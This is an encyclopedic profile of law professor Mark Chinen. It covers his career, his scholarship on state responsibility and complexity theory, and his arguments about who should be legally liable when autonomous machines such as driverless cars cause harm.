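# Mark Chinen: his career in international law and his writing on responsibility for autonomous machines

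## Education, law practice and posts at Seattle University

Mark A. Chinen is a professor at Seattle University School of Law who writes on international law and the law of artificial intelligence. In his work on AI, he mainly asks who should answer for a harm when a machine's decision led to it. He has published two books on the subject, *Law and Autonomous Machines* (2019) and *The International Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He took a degree in divinity before studying law, and practised law in Washington, D.C., for seven years before joining the university in 1996.

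### The question and its terms

Legal responsibility means being answerable in law for a harm, through compensation, punishment or some other sanction. An autonomous machine is a machine or software system that selects its own actions without step-by-step human direction. The usual examples are self-driving cars and weapons that pick their own targets. Autonomy is a matter of degree. The 2022 interview *On Autonomous Vehicles, AI Bias, and Law*, from the religion and AI organisation AI and Faith, mentions an example from Chinen's first book: even a mousetrap is an autonomous system of a kind, though its behaviour raises hardly any legal questions.

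Most liability rests on fault. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message must pay because the driver neglected a duty of care. *Strict Liability* (Wagner, 2012), an encyclopedia entry that compares European legal systems, defines strict liability as liability for injury or damage without intention or negligence. The injured person must still show the harm and its cause, but need not show that anyone was careless. German and French law have their own doctrines with a similar purpose, but Wagner stresses that they differ from the common-law version in substance as well as in name.

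Chinen explained the idea to AI and Faith by comparing AI systems to animals. If a company uses an AI system that is plausibly under its control and the system does harm, responsibility is fairly easy to trace to the company. A more sophisticated system might escape its owner's control, as a wild animal can, but the law could still hold the owner liable simply because they own it.

Chinen doubts how far strict liability can be extended to autonomous machines, though it seems a ready answer to the problem they pose. In *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility* (2016), the article that became his first book, he grants that strict liability doctrines exist but argues that liability generally fits more easily within the law when the person who pays is also personally to blame. The more a machine decides for itself, the harder it is to find such a person, and the more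 the law has to rely on a form of liability mostly reserved for special cases.

### Education

Chinen spent 1979–80 at Waseda University in Tokyo and graduated from Pomona College, in California, in 1981 with a bachelor's degree in Asian studies. In 1984 he received a Master of Divinity, the degree many American churches expect of their clergy, magna cum laude from Yale Divinity School. He then earned a J.D., the standard American law degree, from Harvard Law School in 1988. These dates come from his curriculum vitae, which runs to early 2024.

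At Harvard he was an editor of the school's international law journal in 1986–87, and in 1987 he was a teaching fellow for Robert Coles, a psychiatrist known for his books on the moral lives of children. The journal also printed his first legal publication, which dealt with the lawsuits over the December 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. It focused on *forum non conveniens*, the doctrine that lets a court dismiss a case because a court elsewhere is better placed to hear it. Foreign victims who sue a multinational company in the United States often meet this obstacle. Chinen does not connect Bhopal with his later work in the interviews he has given about AI, but a reader might infer a link, since Bhopal also involved grave harm for which responsibility was hard to trace.

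Chinen's training in theology shows more clearly in his work. At Seattle University he has taught Christian Perspectives on the Law, and from 2013 to 2019 he sat on the executive advisory board of the university's School of Theology and Ministry, where he also served on the public theology committee. In 2006 he published a reflection on lawyers and the parable of the Good Samaritan, which grew out of a talk he gave the previous year at a conference on teaching and social justice. He presented on the subject to the Alaska Bar Association in 2013, as part of the continuing education that practising lawyers must complete. More recently he wrote about AI for *Reflections*, the magazine of Yale Divinity School. Kevin Frazier, the law professor who hosted the podcast episode *Mark Chinen on International Human Rights Law* (Frazier, Chinen and Patja, 2024), said he had met very few legal academics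 who had published there.

Chinen also kept his interest in Japan. He lists Japanese law among his scholarly interests and reports an advanced reading knowledge of Japanese, Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. One of his longer articles, from 2005, concerns Article 9 of the Japanese constitution, in which Japan renounces war.

### Covington & Burling, and later practice

From 1989 to 1996 Chinen was an associate at Covington & Burling, a large law firm based in Washington, D.C. The practice fields he lists are mostly commercial, including corporate law, securities, banking, intellectual property, international trade and international business transactions. During his first four years there, he also contributed to and was an associate editor of the *Intellectual Property Fraud Reporter*.

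The list also includes two fields of a different kind, public interest litigation and human rights. They stand out because Chinen would argue three decades later that international human rights should guide the governance of AI. But the list includes no clients or cases and doesn't show how he divided the seven years among the eight fields. The introduction to the AI and Faith interview, which covers the same period, mentions only trade, banking, and corporate and securities law. He was probably mainly a business lawyer who had some contact with human rights work.

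Since 2013, the year he became a full professor, he has also practiced law as a solo attorney under his own name. He gives legal advice and expert testimony in disputes or transactions involving general contract law, corporate governance, international investment contracts and entertainment contracts. As of early 2024, he still listed the practice as open. He also listed himself as a member of the bars of Washington State, the District of Columbia and three federal courts, including the Court of International Trade, which hears disputes over customs duties and other import measures.

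### Posts and offices at Seattle University

Chinen has spent his whole academic career at Seattle University School of Law, where he became an assistant professor in 1996, an associate professor in 2002 and a full professor in 2013. He still held that post in July 2026, when *Career Faculty*, a page for the school's technology law programme, listed him as Professor of Law with artificial intelligence as his expertise.

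When Chinen was promoted to associate professor, he also became director of the Master of Laws in American Studies, a graduate programme in United States law for lawyers trained abroad. He ran it from 2002 to 2007. His courses include an introduction to the American legal system. Students trained abroad need this kind of class first, because many come from countries where lawyers reason from a code and seldom cite earlier cases.

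While running the programme, he was also president of the university's Academic Assembly from 2004 to 2006. Much of his later committee work involved hiring and evaluating colleagues. He chaired the personnel review committee in 2005–06 and again in 2011–12, co-chaired faculty appointments in 2009–10, and in 2019 joined the university committee on rank and tenure, where he still served in early 2024. He was on the dean search committee in 2021–22, when the university chose Anthony E. Varona to lead the law school. From 2015 to 2021 he chaired a committee on graduates' success in the bar exam, which they must pass to practise law.

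He has held two posts at the University of Washington, also in Seattle. He taught international trade at its law school as a part-time lecturer in the spring of 2011. He was an affiliate professor at the university from 2017 to 2022 and sat on a doctoral supervisory committee.

### Teaching

Chinen's courses match his years in practice quite closely. He has taught contracts, business entities (the law of companies and partnerships), international business transactions, international trade and a simulation course on business deals. Most of his other courses are in international law: public international law, which governs relations between states; advanced topics in the same subject; the law of globalisation; and international investment law, which protects foreign investors against the governments of the countries they invest in.

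Chinen began teaching artificial intelligence law later. In spring 2022, Seattle University School of Law's magazine, *Lawyer* (2022), published his essay on AI but still described him as a teacher of contracts and international law. AI and Faith's *Mark Chinen*, an undated profile that predates his second book, lists courses on AI and legal responsibility first. The law school's 2026 listing mentions only AI, but the page covers technology law, so it is weak evidence that he has stopped teaching his earlier subjects.

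He came to the new field as a lawyer, with no technical training on record. On the podcast with Frazier and colleagues in October 2024, he said he was not mathematically inclined and urged other lawyers not to let how technical AI seems keep them out of the debate. By early 2024, however, he had joined two professional societies of computer scientists, the Association for Computing Machinery and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

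Chinen was the law school's William C. Oltman Professor of Teaching Excellence from 2008 to 2010, and he received its Outstanding Professor Award in 2009. At his formal installation in the Oltman chair on October 29, 2009, he gave a talk that the *Seattle Journal for Social Justice* published as *Teaching as a Form of Love* (2010). In May 2014, he gave a conference talk at Seattle University on whether the law allows colleges to nurture their students' spirituality.

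Chinen has also taught people outside law school. He spoke on the World Trade Organization to the Seattle chapter of the League of Women Voters in 2001, and on the Japanese peace clause to a section of the state bar in 2009. In February 2018 he was on a panel about global trade at the University of Washington's Tacoma campus. Two weeks later he was on a panel at his own law school about whether international law is adequate to protect the ozone layer and the climate.

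### Work on race and the courts

In 2021 Chinen joined the Washington State Supreme Court's Minority and Justice Commission, which is concerned with racial and ethnic bias in the state's courts. He was still a member in early 2024. In May 2023 he moderated a session on the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans and its legacy at the annual meeting of a national consortium on racial and ethnic fairness in the courts. AI and Faith also describes him as a fellow of the Fred T. Korematsu Center for Law and Equality, a centre named after the man who defied the wartime order removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast and lost his case in the United States Supreme Court in 1944.

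In October 1999, three years into his academic career, Chinen spoke about Asian Americans in law teaching at a national meeting of Asian and Pacific Islander law students. That academic year he also helped publicize a conference of Asian Pacific American law professors. At Seattle University, he co-chaired a committee on social justice leadership from 2013 to 2016 and served on a task force on inclusive excellence from 2017 to 2019.

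## Research on international law and the responsibility of states

For most of the three decades before his 2016 article on machines, Chinen wrote about states. In his most developed work from that time, a 2014 article, he asks why citizens should pay when their state breaks international law. He came to the question through game theory, constitutional law and the study of complex systems.

### Articles from 1986 to 2012

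Chinen's first listed publications are the student note on the Bhopal litigation (1986) and a 1989 comment on the court decision *Bank of Hawaii v. Balos*. At Seattle University he wrote on presidential certifications in American foreign policy legislation (1999), on secrecy and democratic decisions (2009) and, with Lana Ellis, on the line between citizens, democratic states and international law (2010). *Crumbs from the Table* (2011–12) pairs international law with the Gospel story of the Syrophoenician woman, a foreigner who asks Jesus to heal her daughter.

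In 2001, Chinen debated two other law professors, Goldsmith and Posner, about customary international law, the rules that arise when states follow a general and consistent practice out of a sense of legal obligation. In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), Goldsmith and Posner denied that the sense of obligation explains anything. They used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to argue that states comply out of self-interest. In *Game Theory and Customary International Law* (2001), Chinen set out to assess how much game theory could add to the understanding of international law and to contest their conclusions. The *Michigan Journal of International Law* (2001) published his article, their reply and his afterword in one issue.

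Part of the dispute concerned the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would gain if both cooperated. The two sides agreed that a large group of states would be very unlikely to solve such a game without a central forum. But Chinen (2001), in *Afterword*, imagined a world of ten states, each playing a separate two-player dilemma with each of the other nine. If most of the pairs settled on cooperation, he argued, the result would be as much a general norm as cooperation in a single ten-player game. He conceded that he had no empirical evidence, whereas his opponents had offered several examples of state behaviour.

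The afterword also touches on a theme that became central to his later work. In game-theory models where strategies evolve, the results depend heavily on the starting point. Chinen thought this fitted a growing view that many developments owe more to chance than to efficient choice, citing Seattle's rise as an aerospace centre.

*Article 9 of the Constitution of Japan* (2005) examined three disputes over the constitution's peace clause: whether Japan may use force to defend itself and keep its Self-Defense Forces, whether it may help defend an ally, and whether it may take part in United Nations operations. Chinen then used research on how people make constitutional decisions to study the debate over revising the clause, and looked for lessons for Japan and other countries.

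### Complexity theory

Complexity theory is the study of systems in which many interacting parts produce behaviour that nobody could predict by studying the parts separately. A flock of birds is the usual example. Each bird follows a few simple rules, such as keeping up and avoiding collisions, and together they form a V that no bird planned. Scholars call such a system a complex adaptive system if it persists and adjusts to its surroundings.

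Chinen first applied the theory to finance in a paper he gave in Johannesburg in October 2010. He published it as a chapter in 2011 and updated it in 2018 as *Governing Complexity*. The chapter starts from the financial crisis of 2008–09 and draws on a computer simulation by the economist Frank Westerhoff. Artificial traders in the simulation could follow rising prices, trade on an asset's underlying value or do nothing. Their interactions produced bubbles and crashes without any outside shock, and a small tax on transactions calmed the market. If real economies work this way, Chinen argues, regulators can plan for the short term but cannot forecast the long term. They should expect to revise their rules often and should distrust any rule presented as right for all places. He leaves open whether real economies do work this way, because statistical studies of economic data disagree.

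He also denies that complexity theory can supply values. Paul Cilliers, a philosopher whose work he relies on, drew an ethic of diversity from it. Chinen replies that the theory may help explain how diverse societies thrive but cannot show that anyone ought to value such success. He treats inclusion as a separate commitment and asks how far it is achieved in finance, where ordinary people suffer in a crisis under rules they had no part in making. The G20, a group of large economies, replaced the smaller G7 as the main forum for these rules, but most states still do not belong to it.

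### What a state owes when it breaks the law

Chinen (2014), in *Complexity Theory and the Horizontal and Vertical Dimensions of State Responsibility*, took up a similar problem in another field. State responsibility is the international law on what follows when a state breaks an international obligation. Its leading statement is a set of 2001 draft articles by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. A state that commits a wrongful act must still perform the obligation, stop any continuing breach, and make full reparation for the injury. Reparation can take the form of restitution, which restores the earlier situation, compensation for damage that restitution does not cover, or satisfaction, such as an apology, where neither is enough.

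Under these articles the state is a single legal person, and an official's act counts as the act of the state. Ordinary citizens have no place in the analysis, although they bear much of the cost. Chinen quotes the political theorist Avia Pasternak, who points out that a government can recover what it has paid by raising taxes or spending less on public services. The sums can be very large. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, a United Nations commission awarded $52 billion in compensation, which Iraq paid through oil sales.

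Chinen calls a state's duties to other states horizontal and its duties to its own citizens vertical. He thinks two developments have made these duties more likely to conflict. By the time he wrote, 161 states had joined the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers health, education and an adequate standard of living. States had also made some 3,000 bilateral trade and investment agreements, many of which let a foreign investor bring a claim directly against the host state. A state may realise some of the Covenant's rights gradually, as its resources allow, so a large award to an investor can slow progress on them even when it causes no violation.

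The draft articles do little to protect citizens from this. A state cannot plead its domestic law to avoid reparation. It may refuse restitution that would be far more burdensome than compensation, but the articles set no express limit on compensation. The Commission considered a clause against awards that would deprive a population of its means of subsistence, but rejected it because states might abuse it and no precedent existed.

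### The case of Paraguay

Chinen's main example is Paraguay, which faced two international cases at the same time. In 2010 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on its treatment of the Xákmok Kásek, an indigenous community. Paraguay had failed to give members in immediate danger access to water, food, health care and education, and the court found that this violated their right to a decent life. It also held the state responsible for 13 deaths from disease. Paraguay had argued that it already ran health and education programmes for the community, but the court found them inadequate.

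Meanwhile SGS, a Swiss company, had brought a claim under an investment treaty between Paraguay and Switzerland. In 2012 the arbitrators awarded SGS $39 million, plus interest and half the costs of the arbitration.

Neither case affected the other. As Chinen notes, Paraguay apparently never told the court that it lacked the money to help the community, and never asked the arbitrators to take the community into account. The deaths came before the award, so the award cannot have contributed to them. Chinen also reports a colleague's caution that a state that saved money on reparations would not spend all of it on human rights. In this example of conflicting obligations, Paraguay owed money to an investor and care to some of its own citizens, and the law of state responsibility had no rule for a state that could not afford both.

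Some lawyers have tried to find a limit on the damages a state must pay in existing law. Ian Brownlie, an arbitrator in a case against the Czech Republic, argued in a separate opinion in 2003 that damages should reflect their effect on a country's economy. He doubted that the Czech Republic had accepted the risk of "national economic disaster" when it signed an investment treaty. He also pointed to the 1951 peace treaty with Japan, which recognised that Japan could not pay full reparations and keep a viable economy. The tribunal still ordered the Czech Republic to pay $267 million, and Chinen thinks most lawyers could easily dismiss Brownlie's position as a minority view.

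Chinen also does not think lawyers can solve the problem by ranking one body of law above the other. A state could escape paying for serious wrongs if human rights always came first, and the people it had injured have human rights too. But if reparation always came first, human rights would have to give way to preserve a system that is supposed to protect them.

### Why citizens should pay

Chinen then turned to the philosophy of collective responsibility. Philosophers ask whether a group itself can be responsible, which kinds of group can be, when responsibility passes down to members, and what consequences should follow. Most agree that responsibility does not pass down automatically, because a judgement about a group does not logically imply a judgement about any one member. Something must connect the member with the wrong.

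One possible connection is that the citizen shares the state's goals. International law already holds officials individually responsible if they take part in certain wrongs, especially human rights violations. Other citizens are connected to the state's goals mainly through elections. The political theorist Anna Stilz argues that citizens can be held responsible for what a democratic state does because such a state takes their rights into account. Chinen objects that this rule would excuse dictatorships, whose people consented to nothing, while holding democracies fully responsible. It would also let a majority give up the rights of a minority. He also doubts that voters in a large modern state influence any particular decision enough to count as having agreed to pay for it.

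The argument from shared benefits is that people who gain from the state should also bear its burdens. Richard Vernon, another political theorist, points out that a sanction may burden a citizen far more than the state has benefited them, and that most citizens were born into these benefits and never chose them. States also protect some vulnerable people without requiring anything in return. Chinen doubts that benefits can be traded against human rights, even if lawyers could measure what each person had gained.

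Amy Sepinwall grounds responsibility in citizenship, which in her view includes a commitment to face judgement together with one's fellow citizens. Chinen answers that most people are citizens by birth and cannot realistically emigrate. He also rejects the idea that questions about citizens matter less because the state is the basic unit of international law. The state may be the most powerful actor in international law, he argues, but that does not give its interests priority over those of its citizens.

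Pasternak's own proposal is more modest. She separates punishment, which expresses moral condemnation, from liability, which only compensates people who were harmed. She argues that citizens should not share their state's punishment but may share its liability. Chinen accepts that liability carries less blame, but he thinks a victim's need for compensation does not explain why people who did nothing wrong should provide it.

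### How complexity theory explains the gap

Chinen believes these justifications fall short because of the nature of the state, which he describes as a complex adaptive system. It emerges from the interactions of individuals, families and groups, and from the tools that hold large populations together, such as language, law and religion. It tends to outlast even its most powerful leaders, and it affects the people whose interactions gave rise to it. On this view, the state is more than a stand-in for its officials or citizens, which supports the usual premise of international law that the state itself can bear responsibility.

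But the same account makes it hard to pass responsibility down from a state to its citizens. In a complex system, ordinary acts can combine into an outcome that bears no clear relation to any of them. Chinen cites David Bella's example of scientists working for a government organisation that made biological weapons. They followed fairly simple working rules and incentives, and together they produced a weapon of mass destruction. If states work like this, even a citizen who approves of an act of the state may have no meaningful connection with it. Chinen concludes that any rule making citizens pay will be "a kind of strict liability" and partly arbitrary.

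The theory is less necessary to his case than he suggests. People's lack of choice over their citizenship is a reason to doubt that they agreed to pay, whether or not the state is a complex system. The theory adds a reason to expect that nobody will find a better justification. That reason assumes that responsibility requires a traceable connection between a person's conduct and the harm. Sepinwall would reject that assumption, since she thinks citizenship is enough to make a person responsible.

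The argument may also prove too much, because if nobody can foresee the long-term results of an action in a complex system, it becomes harder to hold anyone responsible, including a state. Chinen acknowledges this and reports that some theorists still find enough short-term freedom of action to justify individual responsibility. He leaves open whether a state has similar freedom. He also says that complexity theory may apply to social groups only by analogy, but he thinks his conclusion would be much the same even then.

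### The objection that the state is a legal concept

Many international lawyers would set aside the question of what a state really is. James Crawford, who oversaw the last stage of the Commission's work on the draft articles, held that a state is a legal status that attaches to a certain state of affairs, not a fact in the way that a chair is. If the law defines a state as something that can owe and break obligations, lawyers need not answer the question. Roberto Ago, who had led the work earlier, feared that picturing the state as a living body, with people as its organs, would leave no room for individual responsibility.

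Chinen accepts that the legal definition avoids some hard questions, but he does not think it is enough on its own. He argues that the usual legal tests for statehood mention a population, a territory and a government, terms meant to describe real things. He also argues that law that strays too far from reality may become ineffective or irrelevant, and that reality includes citizens who go without services because their state must pay an award. In answer to Ago, he adds that people can be part of a complex system and still have some freedom to act.

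### Partial remedies

Chinen expects no full solution, so he follows the legal scholars J.B. Ruhl and James Salzman, who recommend small repairs to parts of a complex problem. He proposes that courts and arbitrators assess how reparations would affect the human rights of the responsible state's citizens. They would weigh the gravity of the wrong and the harm to the injured side against these rights, and ask whether a less damaging remedy was available. Pasternak's work suggests the objection that states imprison criminals even though the criminals' innocent families suffer. Chinen replies that imprisonment does not usually violate the family's rights, whereas reparations could force a state to break its legal duties to its citizens.

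He also considers a general law of responsibility that would cover states, individuals and international organisations. It could deal with all these conflicts in one framework, but decision-makers would be even further from the citizens affected.

Another possibility is to control who bears the cost. Pasternak describes three methods: charge people in proportion to their involvement, charge a few at random, or charge everyone equally. She considers the proportional method the fairest but hard to carry out, and settles on equal shares. Chinen suggests that a state could instead reserve its reduced budget for those who need it most. People would still lose services they had a right to, and international judges might have to oversee spending decisions that national governments normally make.

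Finally, he returns to consent. If citizens agreed to pay, making them do so would be more legitimate, but the earlier objections to relying on consent remain. He also sees a contradiction in current practice. International bodies often rely on national legislatures to approve measures such as economic reforms, which makes those measures look democratic, yet a state cannot cite a law its own legislature passed to excuse breaking an international obligation.

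In *The Standard of Compensation for Takings* (2016), Chinen examined a long debate over what a state owes a foreign investor when it takes the investor's property. One side demands full market value, including expected profits, and the other demands "appropriate" compensation, which can be much less. Chinen argues that a rational investor adjusts for the risk of loss under either standard, and adjusts less if the investment seems secure. These adjustments have a cost for the host state, so a rule that reduced awards to protect its citizens could leave them paying part of the difference in advance, through worse terms from investors.

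### From states to machines

Wheatley (2016), in *The Emergence of New States in International Law*, wrote that complexity theory had made a limited impact on international law and listed Chinen's 2014 article as one of four notable exceptions.

The clearest link between that article and Chinen's work on AI is in his 2016 article on machines. There he asks the same four questions about groups, discusses many of the same philosophers, including Pasternak and Vernon, and repeats some passages almost word for word. In a long footnote, number 79, he still considers whether citizens should pay for what their state has done. Chinen explains the connection by treating a person and a machine that cause harm together as a "group" of two. He also reuses an idea from *Governing Complexity*, which he took from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, that people apply existing concepts to new problems, often with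 unforeseen results.

Chinen's reasons for changing subject are less clear. He credits a former student, David Faber, with first alerting him to the problem of citizens and state responsibility, but no similar account of his turn to machines is known. The claim that his earlier work led to the later is an inference. The shared passages make it likely that he saw the new problem as a version of the old one, though something else may have first drawn his attention to machines.

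## The article and book on harm caused by autonomous machines

In his 2016 article, Chinen asks when one party should be legally responsible for what another has done, a question he had asked about states two years earlier and now applies to machines. He calls this associational responsibility, which means holding someone responsible for a harm because of their link to whoever or whatever caused it, even if they were not personally at fault. He expects many people to find it hard to accept, and he spends most of the article working out what would follow.

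### Old tools for a new problem

Chinen starts from Balkin's idea that legal and moral concepts are tools, just as machines are, and that people have to alter their tools to suit the new situations they create by using them. Chinen thinks law and machines will change each other in this way. He thinks existing law already guides what engineers develop, so he disagrees with observers who say that technology is outpacing the law.

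How well existing law works depends on how close the machine's action is to human activity and how much the machine decides for itself. A man who damages his neighbour's bushes with pruning shears is plainly responsible. The case of a company that uses a sophisticated machine for a definite purpose is only slightly harder, and Chinen thinks existing law can handle it with some changes. The law runs into difficulty when a machine does something that the person using it neither ordered nor could have foreseen.

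Chinen traces the problem to ordinary moral views. On most accounts since Aristotle, people are responsible only for what they did knowingly and freely. The philosopher Gary Watson adds that it is unfair to impose sanctions on people who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less responsible its programmers and commanders seem for what it does, and he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Chinen points out that this conclusion does not carry over to law, where anything not expressly prohibited is allowed, so a machine could be legal to use even though nobody would be held responsible for the harm it did.

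This is the responsibility gap, and Chinen dislikes both ways of dealing with it. If nobody is held responsible, consumers and civilians bear the harm, and manufacturers lose a reason to be careful. If people are held responsible by association, the result seems unfair, and he argues that it also weakens incentives, since people who are liable however they act have less reason to take care. His point about incentives is weaker than his point about fairness, because he notes in a footnote on the economics of accidents that strict liability raises the price of hazardous products, so some buyers turn to safer ones.

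### One collision under four rules

In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) imagines a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, Mrs Arnold, who darts in front of it. The collision is a good test of the available rules, and Chinen discusses Vladeck's solution at some length.

Mrs Arnold could first try products liability, the law on harm from defective goods. If a sensor failed, she must show that it did not meet the manufacturer's own specification and that the failure contributed to the accident. Her task is harder if everything worked as designed. Some courts ask whether the car was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and others ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost. If the car needed 15 feet to stop and a safer one would need 12, she would have to hire an engineer to show that 12 feet was feasible, and probably an economist to show that the accidents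 avoided would justify the expense.

Even so, Vladeck thinks existing law can handle most collisions. Courts can infer a defect from a pattern of failures even if nobody finds the cause. Engineers never identified a specific defect behind the sudden acceleration of certain Toyota cars, but an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in one case. Toyota then moved to settle about 400 injury claims.

Andrea Bertolini, whom Chinen cites only in footnotes, argues that current law should be adequate for robots in general and doubts that they will achieve "strong autonomy". A RAND Corporation guide also applies the existing rules to autonomous vehicles. If Bertolini is right about autonomy, the responsibility gap may never include more than a few unusual cases. Chinen does not refute this view, but assumes from the start that there is no upper limit on how sophisticated machines will become.

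He reports doubts about whether people like Mrs Arnold could win. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who wrote a book on the law of artificial agents, think claimants will find it hard to show that a better design was available. If the user had to configure the machine, the manufacturer may also argue that the user broke the chain of causation. But these are mostly problems of proof, and a legislature could ease them without changing anyone's idea of responsibility.

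Agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf, would treat the car as a chauffeur. The owner would then pay for harm the car caused while doing its job, and Mrs Arnold would not need to prove a defect. But an employer may escape liability when an employee leaves work to do something personal, which lawyers call a "frolic and detour", and an autonomous car might do something similar. Mrs Arnold would then have to turn back to the manufacturer and argue that it had built a car that could stray from its task. The approach also faces a formal obstacle, because a leading summary of American agency law says that an agent must be a person.

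Vladeck proposes strict liability for another version of the accident. In this one, the car has instructions to avoid hitting a human at all costs and could swerve into a brick wall without unreasonable risk to its passengers, but it brakes gently and hits Mrs Arnold. Although nothing broke and no human chose this outcome, Vladeck would still make the car's creators pay. He argues that people hurt through no fault of their own deserve compensation, though this reason fits Mrs Arnold poorly because she ran into the road. He also argues that companies can spread the cost through their prices, that the rule would save the expense of a long search for fault, and that its predictability would help innovation.

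The manufacturer might have bought the crucial part or code from another company, so Vladeck would make all the companies that worked on the car jointly liable. He adapts this from a doctrine called common enterprise, which courts normally use against related companies that have done wrong together, but his version would apply even where no company has done wrong.

Chinen thinks this settles who pays but extends responsibility by association even further. A shared purpose may justify punishing conspirators, whose purpose is criminal, but these companies share the good purpose of building a useful car. Soldiers also share a mission, and the law does not blame all of them for one soldier's war crime. Shared profit is no better a reason, because the companies profit unequally and making money from a car is different from hitting a pedestrian. Asking what each engineer could have foreseen does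 not help much either. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote a book on moral machines, point out that hundreds of engineers may work on one machine, and perhaps none of them fully understands how it will react to new situations.

These objections would be stronger if Vladeck's proposal were broader. He limits his rule to accidents where nobody can reasonably infer a defect, and he accepts that there may be no such accidents. He also defends the rule as a kind of insurance and does not suggest that the companies deserve blame. Making a company pay without fault is less troubling than making an individual engineer do so, because the company can plan for the cost.

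No-fault insurance would pay Mrs Arnold without a lawsuit. Chinen grants that it pools the risk and does not require a culprit. But he objects, as he did to Pasternak, that a victim's need does not explain why blameless people should pay, and he adds that insured people may take more risks. He also suggests that injured people may lose something if nobody is held to account. Jason Thompson and colleagues surveyed 934 road accident survivors, who all had similar access to compensation, and found that those who held others responsible for their injuries recovered less well. Chinen infers that money alone may not be enough, though he admits it is unclear whether these people would have done better if the person they blamed had suffered some consequence. He also cites a study that found more depression among people who thought a crash was their own fault.

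Chinen and Vladeck assess the record of no-fault motor insurance differently. He cites a 1987 study that found lower premiums, while Vladeck, citing later research, writes that these schemes have not worked as people hoped.

Chinen also considers a more radical idea from F. Allan Hanson, who treats a person and the technology they use as one "extended agency" that bears responsibility as a whole. Chinen replies that only the human would feel the penalty. It is also hard to say how closely someone must be tied to a machine to count as part of the agency, since people use one device after another all day. He concludes that the belief in individual responsibility is too deep to change much, and that the gap will probably persist.

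### Machines that obey the law

If the gap persists, designers have a strong reason to build machines that do less harm. The simplest method is to program a car with the traffic code. Chinen thinks this method has limits, because some law cannot be turned into rules a machine can follow and designers cannot anticipate every situation. Many legal questions also arise only after the machine has acted, when someone has to judge what it did. He therefore expects designers to aim for machines that can weigh moral considerations. Wallach and Allen would give these machines general principles and also let them learn from particular cases.

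Patrick Hew argued in 2014 that no foreseeable technology could produce a moral agent. By his definition, even a mousetrap is intelligent, because it senses the mouse and acts without human help. But humans supplied its rules, so nobody praises or blames the trap. Hew surveyed the AI methods of the time and concluded that humans supplied the rules in those too. He allowed one possible exception, for a neural network whose units come to define one another's rules, as long as humans don't provide the connection weights. That exception matters more now because most leading AI systems are neural networks that get their weights from training, though Hew could still reply that humans choose the training.

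Chinen calls Hew's argument unanswerable in a sense, since it resembles the old claim that nobody is free if physical laws determine everything. He offers two examples against it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores images of the ground and records how hard each patch was to cross. The rover falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave it no command, and the programmer implemented the learning method correctly. The rover relied on data it had gathered after landing, so Matthias thinks nobody is to blame.

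The legal scholar Lawrence Solum imagines an electronic trustee that manages thousands of trusts and can pass difficult decisions to a human. Solum finds it strange to call the human the real trustee if that person has never had anything to do with most of the trusts. Chinen adds that blaming the human would seem strained if the system made one serious mistake after handling thousands of trusts well.

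Both examples make it harder to blame a particular person, but neither shows that the machine is a moral agent. They also leave out the organisation that decided to send a learning rover to Mars or to let software run a trust. Hew would hold that organisation responsible, and a court probably would too.

### Punishment and legal personhood

Some writers have asked whether a machine could itself be punished. J. Storrs Hall describes a robot that maximizes its money and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It would normally take the $10, but a $6 fine for doing so would leave it with only $4, so it takes the $5 instead. The philosopher Peter Asaro objects that people also punish for retribution, to reform offenders and to deter others. Other proposals include deleting the machine's software without a backup or confining the machine to one part of cyberspace. Sparrow doubts that any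 of these would be fully satisfactory, because he thinks punishment involves suffering. Chinen notes that this raises the question of whether it would be ethical to build a machine that could feel something like pain.

Legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, avoids much of this. Ships and corporations have it, and nobody needs to show that they are conscious. If a car were a legal person, Mrs Arnold could sue the car itself, an option Vladeck also considers. The law might require the car to be backed by a minimum amount of capital or to carry insurance.

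Chinen's best objection to personhood for machines is in a footnote. Unless machines can earn and keep their own income, compensation must still come from some human or company, and the law must still specify which one. Personhood might make it easier for Mrs Arnold to bring a claim, but it would not explain why whoever finally pays should have to.

He also expects that once machines have legal duties, people will ask whether they should have rights. In the interview with AI and Faith, he said that legal personhood would give a machine something close to property and would be a small step towards treating it as a person. He mentioned research into rough machine equivalents of emotion and pain, which he thought would encourage arguments that AI systems are like people. But he said the idea that people should start treating them that way "seems very far in the future to me".

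### How far to trace responsibility

The article opens with Asaro's call for theories of responsibility that fit large systems of people and machines, and Chinen returns to it at the end. He thinks the law would have little difficulty with machines that had the same rights and duties as humans, because it could treat each one like any other individual. The hardest cases would involve machines too independent for their designers or owners to take the blame, but not independent enough to take it themselves.

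Investigators of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster found it hard to say who or what was at fault. Chinen argues that this problem of association becomes pressing only if society wants to hold individual engineers and managers responsible, not only their companies. This is a large concession, because much of the responsibility gap closes if society is content for the manufacturer to pay. A harder question remains about whether a company's payment is enough when people want to know which human was at fault.

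Chinen ends with the irony that people's reluctance to answer for one another could lead them to build machines that are alien in some ways and wholly human in others.

### The book and the 2022 interview

Chinen (2019) developed this argument over 264 pages in *Law and Autonomous Machines*. The publisher's summary makes the same forecast as the article, and the book's ten chapters follow a similar order. After "The emerging challenge" and "Existing law and other forms of governance", Chinen turns to "Individual responsibility" and "The legal and moral responsibility of groups". The next two chapters separate two kinds of reform that the article treats together, changing what responsibility means ("Reframing responsibility") and changing who can bear it ("Altering the responsible agent").

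Three chapters then cover the machine-design approach: "Law-abiding machines and systems", "Moral machines and systems", and "Machines and systems as legal and moral subjects". The last chapter, "Trigger events", has no obvious counterpart in the article. The second chapter's title suggests a wider interest in governance outside the courts, the subject of his 2023 book.

AI and Faith asked Chinen several questions based on the 2019 book, including one about the comparison of AI with animals, which he presented as an example of Balkin's theory. He was cautious about giving engineers too much legal work. He said that traffic and safety rules already strike a rough balance between passengers and pedestrians, and that engineers should start from those rules and leave their interpretation to courts.

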